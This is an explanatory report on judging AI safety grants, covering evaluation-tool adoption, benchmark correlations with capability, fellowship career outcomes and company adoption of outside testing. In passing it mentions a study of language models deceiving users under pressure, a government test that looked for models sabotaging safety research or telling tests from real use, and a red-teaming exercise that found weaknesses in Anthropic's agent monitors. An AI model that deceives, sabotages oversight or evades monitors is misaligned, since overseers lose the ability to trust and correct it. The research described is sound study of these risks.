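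AISI released the Inspect toolkit in May 2024. Its best-documented users are Apollo and METR, two testing groups that gave up their own software for it. AISI reported in June 2026 that Apollo was building all its new tests on Inspect. METR measures how well AI agents handle long tasks. On the page for its earlier tool, *Vivaria*, METR recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is winding down Vivaria's development. METR's *Hawk*, a platform for running large numbers of Inspect tests on cloud computers, also depends on the toolkit. Academic projects that use Inspect include BenchMarker and AstaBench, another benchmark.

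Evidence of government and company use is much vaguer. In December 2025 UK AISI wrote that governments, companies and academics around the world were using its tools, but it did not name them. Six months later it added that other government institutions had adopted Inspect, again without naming any.

The download figures are much larger, but they include automated builds. pepy.tech lists 115.5 million total downloads of *inspect-ai* and 3.7 million in 30 days. Surely far fewer than 3.7 million people test AI models each month. The site's breakdown by version also implies about 24 million downloads in one quarter, or 8 million a month, more than twice the 30-day figure, though the site may have updated the two at different times. Swings that large probably come from automated systems starting and stopping.

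Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, had 455,800 downloads a month but only 687 stars, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*. This is consistent with a modest number of heavy users whose servers keep reinstalling the package. Buying stars would instead produce many stars and few downloads.

Contributor counts have a different problem, because funders can pay for contributions. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect, and some, such as METR's staff, improve the toolkit because they rely on it. But *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a funding request on Manifund, seeks money for such work and lists "Build career capital" among the applicant's goals.

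Inspect Evals relies more on paid coordination. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* how they organize volunteers into five-week groups, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. The collection grew from more than 70 tests in mid-2025 to more than 200 a year later. The tests that the volunteer groups added are outputs of that funding, so they are weaker evidence of demand than tests that unpaid outsiders add because they need them.

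When choosing benchmarks to add to the collection, Abbas and colleagues favor those with research citations and those from major labs or academic groups. A reviewer who treats both inclusion and citations as evidence of a benchmark's value is therefore partly counting citations twice.

AI companies are the users that many safety funders care about most, but outsiders have little evidence of which tools these companies use. Their system cards often give a test's name and score without naming the software that ran it, so a company could use Inspect daily without mentioning it. If a card mentions a grantee's benchmark, the company has run it, but the company also decides which results to publish and what to call them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, criticize Google DeepMind for its use of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some BBQ questions have text that makes the right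 answer clear, and the benchmark's creators included them only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Google DeepMind reported scores on the clear questions as a measure of safety.

### Testing the safety benchmarks

A model that reads more carefully will do better on BBQ's clear questions whether or not it has become less biased. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present this kind of general improvement as progress on safety, and they devised a test of how easily a benchmark can be used this way.

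They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general abilities such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model with principal component analysis, which gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate the models. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They did the same for 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

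A small invented example has five models and two safety tests, X and Y.

| Model | Capability | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 41 | 60 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 48 |
| C | 55 | 63 | 75 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| E | 85 | 78 | 66 |

If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then:

**correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))**

Test X ranks the models in the same order as capability does, except that C and D are swapped. The sum of d² is 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For Test Y, the sum is 14 and the correlation is 0.3.

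Suppose a company releases a model with a capability of 90 and a record score of 80 on Test X. The score is very weak evidence of any safety work, because the existing trend predicts a score close to 80. But if a grantee applies a new training method to model C and raises its Test X score from 63 to 75 without changing its capability, the gain is good evidence for the method. A high correlation between capability and score is mainly a problem when comparing different models. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can avoid it by holding the model constant, but they argue that people tend to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

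The correlations varied widely by type of benchmark. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
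| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answering questions that are hard for people to check | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 0.82, 0.66, 0.46 |
| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ (ambiguous) | 0.33, 0.29, −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around safeguards | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
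| Avoiding harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely tracked model capability. The scoring rule can affect this relationship as much as the subject being tested. Ren and colleagues used the same questions to compare two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the other 0.20. The WMDP correlation is negative almost by design, because the benchmark treats a lack of knowledge as safe and weaker models know less.

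A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability weakens the case for funding work to raise its scores. If bigger models do better on TruthfulQA anyway, companies will deliver that improvement without a safety grant. Ren and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to focus on problems that greater capability doesn't solve or makes worse, such as sycophancy.

Readers raised objections under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper. One pointed out that more capable models are usually newer and may have had more safety training, so a high correlation could partly reflect successful safety work. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a starting point. The objection applies less to the base models, which had not been through chat training,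 and TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability among them.

Another reader noted that the correlation between benchmark scores and capability ignores the size of the score differences. If the best model scores only two points above the worst, a safety method that adds ten points will stand out, even if the scores closely track capability. The author accepted this too. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

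Newer work shows how much these results can depend on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Among the first seven models, those that did well on one benchmark tended to do badly on another, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the picks gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which makes a strong correlation less likely to arise by chance, but the difference between 0.33 and 0.46 in their results could easily be chance.

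Models' safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. It was the worst at recognizing harmless behavior on R-Judge, which tests how well models judge records of what agents did. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the tasks.

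R-Judge's main score, F1, has a different flaw: it can reward a program that can't tell safe behavior from unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2p ÷ (1 + p), where p is the share of records that are unsafe. That share is 52.7 percent, so the program scores 0.69 and beats five of the 21 models.

AgentHarm did better when Wang and colleagues compared it with a separate jailbreak test. After they adjusted for the models' general knowledge, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.72. Both tests measure whether a model will help with something harmful, so the agreement is little evidence about other kinds of safety. Still, a funder should want to see this sort of check before treating a grantee's benchmark as a measure of risk.

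### From use to safer systems

Apollo and METR both tested models before they adopted Inspect, and without it they would probably have kept using their own software. Apollo expected Inspect to provide features that would have taken it months to build, and shared software makes it easier to exchange tests. A funder could estimate the value of these benefits in engineers' time, but they aren't evidence that any model became safer.

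Wide use can also spread mistakes. Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a shared test could reach everyone who relies on it. They check new tests against published results and investigate differences of more than 5 percent. To save money, though, contributors often run only 10 to 20 percent of the questions, or as many as $100 will cover, so they may miss rare but important cases. An error missed this way could lead several organizations to the same wrong conclusion about a model.

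To show that Inspect made a model safer, an outsider would need a case in which an Inspect test revealed a problem that the company's own staff had missed, and the company changed the model or delayed its release because of it. The fix would then have to work on a different test, to rule out that the model had only learned to pass the first one. The most convincing second test would be a sequestered one, which someone else runs on data the developers never see. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, used such tests in TrojAI, its program on tampered models.

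The UK government claims in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute (AISI) already helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are in wide use. To credit the Inspect toolkit, an outsider would also need to know which of those vulnerabilities it helped to find, and whether AISI would have found them with other software. Inspect keeps detailed logs, so AISI or a company could publish the test runs from before and after a fix, at least where doing so would not help attackers.

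## Hires and careers after a grant

Much of the money for AI safety goes to training people. A typical program gives students, engineers or researchers from other subjects a mentor and a project for a few weeks or months, in the hope that they stay in the field. *The Case for AI Safety Capacity-Building Work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says that the team responsible for this kind of grant gave away over $150 million in 2025. Programs usually report their results as the percentage of alumni who now work on AI safety.

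### How a program arrives at its percentage

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), one of the largest programs, pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed people from its first four cohorts, the last of which took part in summer 2023. Seventy-two people responded, or 46 percent. Of those, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment or control and 29 percent did alignment research independently, so 78 percent were in the field.

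A 46 percent response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't answer. If none of the 85 worked in the field, the share of all alumni working in it was 36 percent, and if all of them did, it was 90 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, so the true share was probably below the 78 percent found among respondents.

Rules about whom to count can change a small percentage a lot. MATS first reported that 7 percent of respondents worked on AI capabilities (making models more powerful), then corrected this to 1.4 percent, or one person in 72. Of the five people it first counted, two had finished the program too late for the study and two had answered after the data cutoff. Adding back the two late answers would give 3 of 74, or 4.1 percent. MATS objected that this figure would be misleading because it would leave out several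 other alumni who also answered late.

What counts as "working on AI safety" matters even more. MATS also followed up fellows who had stayed for an extension in spring 2024, and found 61 percent working full-time on AI safety within five months. Only 6 percent of the group had found jobs at safety organizations, while 33 percent were doing independent research and 22 percent were studying for a PhD. These shares add up to 61, so the headline figure seems to include all the PhD students. Another 17 percent had not found employment.

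MATS has since used a figure of 80 percent in its calls for applicants. In one call, the figure was for alumni who had graduated before 2025, which leaves out people who have had little time to find a job. A later call gave it as "about 80% of alumni" with no cutoff date. In both calls, the figure covers work on "AI safety/security", a broader category than the alignment work in the 2024 survey, so the change from 78 to 80 percent is not evidence of a trend.

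In late 2025 another 123 alumni answered a survey. Successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, according to an analysis of MATS's results, which suggests treating the answers as an upper bound on the program's effect. The analysis's employer table is hard to use because it puts 94 percent of the newest cohort at AI safety organizations and 100 percent at frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced models), so most people must be in both columns.

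### Looking people up instead of asking them

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by checking public profiles. For *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni of nine fellowships and estimated that about 80 percent still worked in AI safety. He calls the figure rough because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted as safety work.

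Clay could find only alumni who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and he thinks they are between a third and a half of the total. He found 218 from MATS, which claimed 446 at about that time. One reader suggested that people who leave AI may remove the fellowship from their profile because a new employer won't recognize it. If only 40 percent of the alumni Clay couldn't find still work in the field, then between 53 and 60 percent of all alumni of the nine fellowships do.

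His data also show that adding up the programs' own totals can count people more than once. 21.5 percent of people had done at least one other fellowship, and each program can count them as a success.

GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how societies should govern AI, described its fellows' work in *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). The page has 36 cards, one per fellow, about the projects they worked on from January to April. *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) has the same format. GovAI posted the 2026 page in October, six months after the fellowship ended. It could have asked the fellows about their next jobs by then, but the page gives no employment figures.

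Even so, a list of names is useful because an outsider can look up all 36 people in two years' time and count those who left the field as well as those who stayed. Many programs publish little more than a percentage without names, which doesn't allow that. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work*, checked 17 programs and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had published a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, states that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted.

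### The AI Safety Camp evaluation

AI Safety Camp is a part-time, low-budget program in which teams of newcomers work on a project for some weeks. It is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside evaluation and published it in full. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research tried to estimate how many participants became safety researchers because of the camp. The evaluators surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about 10 percent. They also looked up the careers of 101 people from three of the camps, whether or not they had replied. This gave them four estimates.

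| Who counts as a new researcher | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who first published on AI after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Anyone who called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Those of the 21 without earlier research experience who plausibly changed direction | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Anyone who called the camp pivotal, if nobody who skipped the survey would have | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

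Arb Research considered 7.9 percent the most reasonable rate and settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent. With 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000. Using the highest and lowest rates in the table would widen that range to about $2,900 to $187,500.

The 7.9 percent figure is still a judgment about eight people. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the report, acknowledge that the camp attracts people who are already interested in the subject, so some of the eight may not have needed it. They also disclose that both of Arb's directors are camp alumni and that the directors and the camp's organizers could comment on a draft. Holton, who is not a director, did the investigation independently. The report's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp is one of the two directors. But the report also includes the 1.6 percent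 estimate, which few organizations would publish about themselves.

### Careers that would have happened anyway

All of these studies run into the same difficulty, which a simple invented case makes clear. A program has 100 alumni and 80 of them work in AI safety. If 60 would have done so without the program, it changed 20 careers. The formula for the cost is:

**cost per changed career = total cost ÷ (alumni in the field − alumni who would have been there anyway)**

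MATS offers each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, so 100 fellows cost $2.7 million before housing, meals, travel and staff. If 80 of them later work in AI safety, that is $33,750 per person. If 60 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, the program changed only 20 careers, at $135,000 each. The second figure depends heavily on the 60, which nobody can observe.

| Would have entered anyway | Careers changed | Cost per changed career |
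|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | $67,500 |
| 50 | 30 | $90,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $135,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $270,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $540,000 |
| 80 | 0 | No finite cost |

If the true number is 70 instead of 60, the cost per changed career doubles. If it is 50, the cost falls by a third. A reviewer who thinks 50, 60 and 70 are equally likely should divide the program's total cost by the expected number of changed careers, which is still 20, to get $135,000 per career. Averaging the three costs would give $165,000, which is too high.

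In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this as a sign that many of them would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, though someone might work unpaid for three months because the mentoring is hard to get elsewhere. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24 percent said alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent said alignment research with one. They could pick several answers, so at most 37 percent expected to be doing alignment research that winter. Others might have entered the field a year or two later.

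MATS argues that this arithmetic leaves out its main purpose. Its head, Kidd, has written that the program emphasizes speeding up researchers' careers over converting newcomers. He thinks that without the program, most fellows would realistically move to a research hub on a small grant and hope that a mentor replied to their emails. In the invented case, if the 20 changed careers last five years each, the program adds 100 years of research. If it also gets the other 60 people started six months sooner, it adds another 30. For someone who expects the decisive period to be over in two years, the 20 careers add only 40 years of research within it, so the 30 years from earlier starts matter almost as much. Kidd expects very capable AI soon, which probably explains much of his disagreement with evaluators.

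Survey answers give limited support to the claim about speed. In 2024, 10 percent of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said one to six months. In a better-known result from the same survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure can't be converted into a number of papers because it combines "probably" with the weaker answer "possibly".

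Even a changed career may not add a researcher to the field, because the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good, as Thomas-Walters points out. If 15 of the 20 people took posts that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the program added five researchers at $540,000 each, plus whatever the 15 displaced candidates went on to do. Hiring managers can judge whether this happened better than alumni, who rarely know who else applied. Thomas-Walters found only one organization that had come close to addressing the question, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, which counted 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

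Several programs can also truthfully claim credit for the same career. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, wrote in the MATS survey that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". He had earlier started safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. AI Safety Camp participants told Arb Research that Apollo was one of the projects they had joined with people they met at the camp.

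In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes, or seemed likely to, to name the four main influences on their career path. Sixty percent named a program or organization that its team funded. University groups came up most often, at 25 percent, while only 2 percent named MATS, which was then still small. This is decent evidence that such programs influence people who end up in the field. The survey can't show what share of participants enter the field, because it didn't reach those who chose other careers.

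Better evidence may exist in private. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them.

### When AI companies hire the alumni

Most alumni figures count a job on an AI company's safety team as a success, though people in the field disagree about whether it should count. MATS reports more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR. Because it gives only the total, readers can't tell how many went to the AI companies.

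The case for these hires is that the companies build the models, so a safety method has no effect on a frontier model until someone at the company uses it. Staff can also see training runs and argue about release dates. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS recommended six ways to prepare people better for the field, including access to production codebases, the software behind working products. AI company employees are much more likely to have that access than outsiders. One alumnus in the 2024 survey was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic and hoped the work would inform the company's policies on scaling up its models. The companies have also begun training outside researchers. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

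Critics reply that a foundation may be paying to train staff for a company that could easily afford to train its own. Arb Research put base salaries for technical staff at private organizations at $200,000 to $300,000, compared with about $60,000 for a junior independent researcher, so charities are at a disadvantage in keeping their best people. If a good tester leaves METR for a company that METR tests, the public loses some independent scrutiny. Safety work can also help a company commercially, because customers want models that follow instructions. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and it made chatbots far more useful as products. Kidd himself notes serious disagreement over whether RLHF has been good or bad for safety.

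The effect of a move from an independent group to a company depends heavily on who would otherwise have filled each job. If the company would have found an equally good person for its safety team, the hire did little to make its models safer. If the group can fill the empty post within a month, it hasn't lost much. The worst case for a safety funder is a company with plenty of good applicants hiring from a small group that has none, and the best case is when the group has plenty and the company has none.

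Evidence that company hires are a good result would include a published case in which a former fellow's method changed a model before release, or their findings delayed a release, and some reason to think nobody else at the company would have done the same work. It would also include alumni still being on safety teams after three years. Evidence against would include frequent moves from safety to capabilities teams, long vacancies at independent organizations after staff left for companies, and research by former fellows that mostly became product features.

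There is very little public evidence on either side. The best available is the 2024 MATS survey, which found one capabilities worker among 72 alumni (or three among 74), too few people to settle the question. Alumni on company safety teams generally ticked the box for alignment, and some also ticked the one for capabilities. LinkedIn is not much better, because companies give many researchers the title "member of technical staff" regardless of team. A program could fix this by asking its alumni for their employer and team every year and publishing the totals.

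A job at one of the companies is also not guaranteed. Most of the fellows in MATS's spring 2024 extension wanted to join a frontier lab, but five months later MATS could find no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and had done so.

### Hires as a sign of good research

Hires are a popular measure partly because they happen early. A fellow can have a job offer within weeks, while a paper may take a year and its citations several more. In the 2025 MATS survey, 70 to 75 percent of respondents from the two cohorts of the seventh program had published something since taking part, compared with 33 to 40 percent for the eighth. These groups had only 10 to 20 people each, but the drop is what one would expect if the newer fellows hadn't had time to publish. A funder deciding on a renewal after six months will have little evidence other than jobs.

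A job offer reflects an employer's prediction about a person, based on interviews, references and work samples. That prediction has some value, but employers in this field often predict badly. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior safety researchers and compared first impressions of their promise with later ones on a ten-point scale. The average rating changed by only 0.05 points, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so many individual ratings moved by a point or more. The senior researcher had first rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average". If a few people produce most of the valuable research, a placement rate is a poor guide to a grant's results, because it counts a future research leader and someone who quits after a year equally.

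Programs may also influence hiring without improving anyone's research. In the 2025 survey, 32 people said MATS had helped them with research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The last three can help an employer find a good candidate quickly, which is useful, but they may not make the candidate a better researcher. Arb Research counted camp alumni's publications instead of assessing the quality of their research, because it found the value of work in AI safety too hard to judge.

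The number of hires also depends on how much money employers have. Coefficient Giving funds both MATS and groups that hire its alumni, including Redwood Research. Many independent researchers, who made up 29 percent of respondents in the 2024 survey, also live on grants. If a funder doubles its support for these employers, they will hire more people, and the training program's placement rate may rise even if its fellows are no better than the year before.

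## Adoption by governments and AI companies

Most safety funders hope that their grantees' work will reach the people who build or regulate AI. Adoption is therefore a better sign of success than a paper or a job, and grantees like to report it. In an account of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) listed references by experts and the press to its paper on language models that deceive their users under pressure. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, referred to the paper in a written statement for a US Senate forum on AI.

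### From a mention to a working practice

A mention like Bengio's is the weakest form of adoption. Legislatures publish transcripts and written statements, so anyone can search for a grantee's name and read the context. Apollo's claim is easy to check because Bengio's statement is on a senator's website. But the statement only proves that Bengio thought the paper worth raising, not that any senator read it.

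A policy citation, which is a reference to research in a government or parliamentary document, is somewhat stronger evidence because an official usually chose to include it. The commercial database Overton makes these citations searchable. It also indexes think tanks' publications, so a reviewer should check who wrote the citing document, since a think tank citing its own grant-funded report does not show influence on a government. Overlap between the citing and cited groups can also be less obvious. The UK's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the report's contributors include Charlotte Stix of Apollo and staff of several think tanks. Such overlap is hard to avoid in an expert report, but if the report cites Apollo's work, that is weaker evidence than a citation by officials with no connection to Apollo.

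To show that a government or company adopted a recommendation, an outsider needs both the recommendation and the later decision. The UK government normally responds publicly to parliamentary committees' recommendations. Companies seldom do anything similar, but OpenAI came close with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI staff had trained the model further to test how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and they asked outside assessors to review the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the feedback changed the final procedure. OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR (2025) released a summary of its own advice, so readers can compare the two accounts.

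A binding rule has a dated official text, and often earlier drafts that show when a phrase first appeared. Enforcement is documented separately, for example in records of inspections, fines and court cases. Without those records, an outsider can't tell whether companies follow the rule.

The strongest form of adoption is a practice that people follow, because only this form can lower risk directly, but it is also the hardest to check. Companies publish safety policies and system cards, but they write those themselves, so reports by outsiders who have looked inside the companies are better evidence. One of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise showed the public that Anthropic monitored its agents and that the monitoring had weaknesses.

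The record occasionally covers every step from a grant to a law. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes a case from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, which produced a report by Ash Carter and others on the danger of losing control of the weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the authors to brief the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then stayed to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act with the senators' staff. By 2013, the resulting program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

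Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect", and its lead author helped write the bill, so the evidence of influence is about as strong as such evidence usually gets. Yet Carter and William Perry recalled in a later book that the two senators and their staff had already been working on a similar plan. The report may have persuaded other senators or helped the bill pass sooner, and the foundations would deserve credit for that, but Congress might have passed a similar law anyway.

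### Following grants through linked documents

Senators vouch for few grants, so researchers who study large numbers of grants rely on citations. They find the papers that acknowledge a grant, then search for patents, policy documents or news articles that cite those papers. Some patents also acknowledge a grant directly.

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) applied this method to 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, while about 30 percent produced a paper that a patent later cited. Counting only the direct patents would have found about a third as many grants linked to an invention. They also found no systematic difference between basic and applied research in how often patents cited the results. That is encouraging for funders of theory, though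 AI safety has no equivalent of the biomedical industry, which patents heavily.

*Public use and public funding of science* (Yin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to government documents and news. It linked tens of millions of papers to their funders and to later uses outside science. Papers that governments, journalists and inventors used also tended to be highly cited by scientists, and fields with more public use tended to receive more public money. The second finding could mean that funders choose useful fields, or that well-funded fields produce more usable research.

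Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Funding the Frontier*, built a website for exploring such links. Its data connect 7 million grants and 140 million papers to 10.9 million policy documents, as well as to patents, clinical trials and news. To compare funders, they calculate a relative impact index:

**relative impact index = share of the funder's grants with a given kind of impact ÷ share of all grants with that kind of impact**

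Suppose a foundation has made 40 grants, and policy documents cite papers from 6 of them, or 15 percent. If the figure for all grants in the database is 5 percent, the foundation's policy index is 15 ÷ 5, or 3, which means its grants are three times as likely as the average grant to have a policy citation.

With so few grants, one more acknowledgement can change the index noticeably. If a seventh group had acknowledged the foundation, the index would be 3.5. The index also counts a grant with one citation in a minor report the same as a grant with 500. Like citation scores, it depends on the comparison group. If 15 percent of all AI grants had a policy citation, the foundation's index against other AI funders would be only 1.

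The website also adds up the policy citations of each grant's papers to give a total for the grant. A government report that cites three papers from one grant therefore adds three to the total. The site also uses whole counting, which credits each funder of a joint paper with all of the paper's citations.

This kind of tracing currently works badly for AI safety. Wang and colleagues limited their analysis to documents published between 2000 and 2021, before most safety papers existed. Grants that no paper acknowledges can't be traced this way. The data have no category for AI companies' safety policies or system cards, where funders of technical work would most like to find their grantees' work. Non-English policy documents are also underrepresented, so influence in China, for example, could easily go unnoticed.

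### How tests for dangerous abilities spread

An outsider has to trace adoption by companies manually, from document to document. Dangerous-capability evaluations are a good example because they have probably spread further than any other idea from safety research. They test whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers.

The team that later became METR tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and OpenAI described the work in the model's system card. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of early models since that launch, so outsiders can confirm the practice from the company's own documents. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI was using METR's measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete and a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

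In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane and colleagues, argued that developers should test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide how to train and release them. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-authors, so at least some people at these companies already agreed with the argument and did not need the paper to persuade them.

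Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied stricter safeguards to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's announcement thanked METR's team for inspiring the approach and helping to design the evaluations. That acknowledgment is the best documentary evidence of influence in this case. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks.

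METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* catalogs what the companies' policies share. The shared elements make a common origin likely, but they don't show who learned from whom. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have followed the research, copied Anthropic, or prepared for demands governments were about to make. It is reasonable to infer that safety research influenced these two companies.

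The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The code of practice of July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to meet that requirement. It describes the evaluations in much more detail than the Act does and in most cases calls for independent outside evaluators. Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who had both co-written the 2023 paper, helped to lead the drafting. Their involvement is documented, but its effect on the text is an inference, since the Act already required evaluations and other drafters could have borrowed from the companies' frameworks.

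Open Philanthropy made a grant to GovAI in 2020. To credit that grant with strengthening the European code, a reviewer would have to believe that it helped make GovAI's work on the 2023 paper possible, that the paper shaped what companies and regulators did, and that the code would otherwise have been weaker. If each claim has a 60 percent chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 22 percent.

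Government testing is easier to document. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, in a simulated AI company as research assistants and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The testers also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. Anyone can therefore confirm that a government body runs such tests and read how. The connection to earlier research is again partly through people, since Jade Leung, another co-author of the 2023 paper, became the institute's chief technology officer.

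Outsiders have also begun to check how companies interpret their own tests. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report from February had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI systems automating research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had adopted the idea of thresholds, but it was still disputed whether the company could tell when a model had crossed one.

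### Letting evaluators inside

Until recently, companies decided what outside testers could publish about them. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's post.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced a different arrangement, under which a team from METR would get access close to an employee's and publish its own risk assessments. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require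 redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings.

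The two OpenAI agreements with the most detailed public terms are those with Apollo and Transluce. The table sets them beside Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Team and length | Six people, no public end date | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
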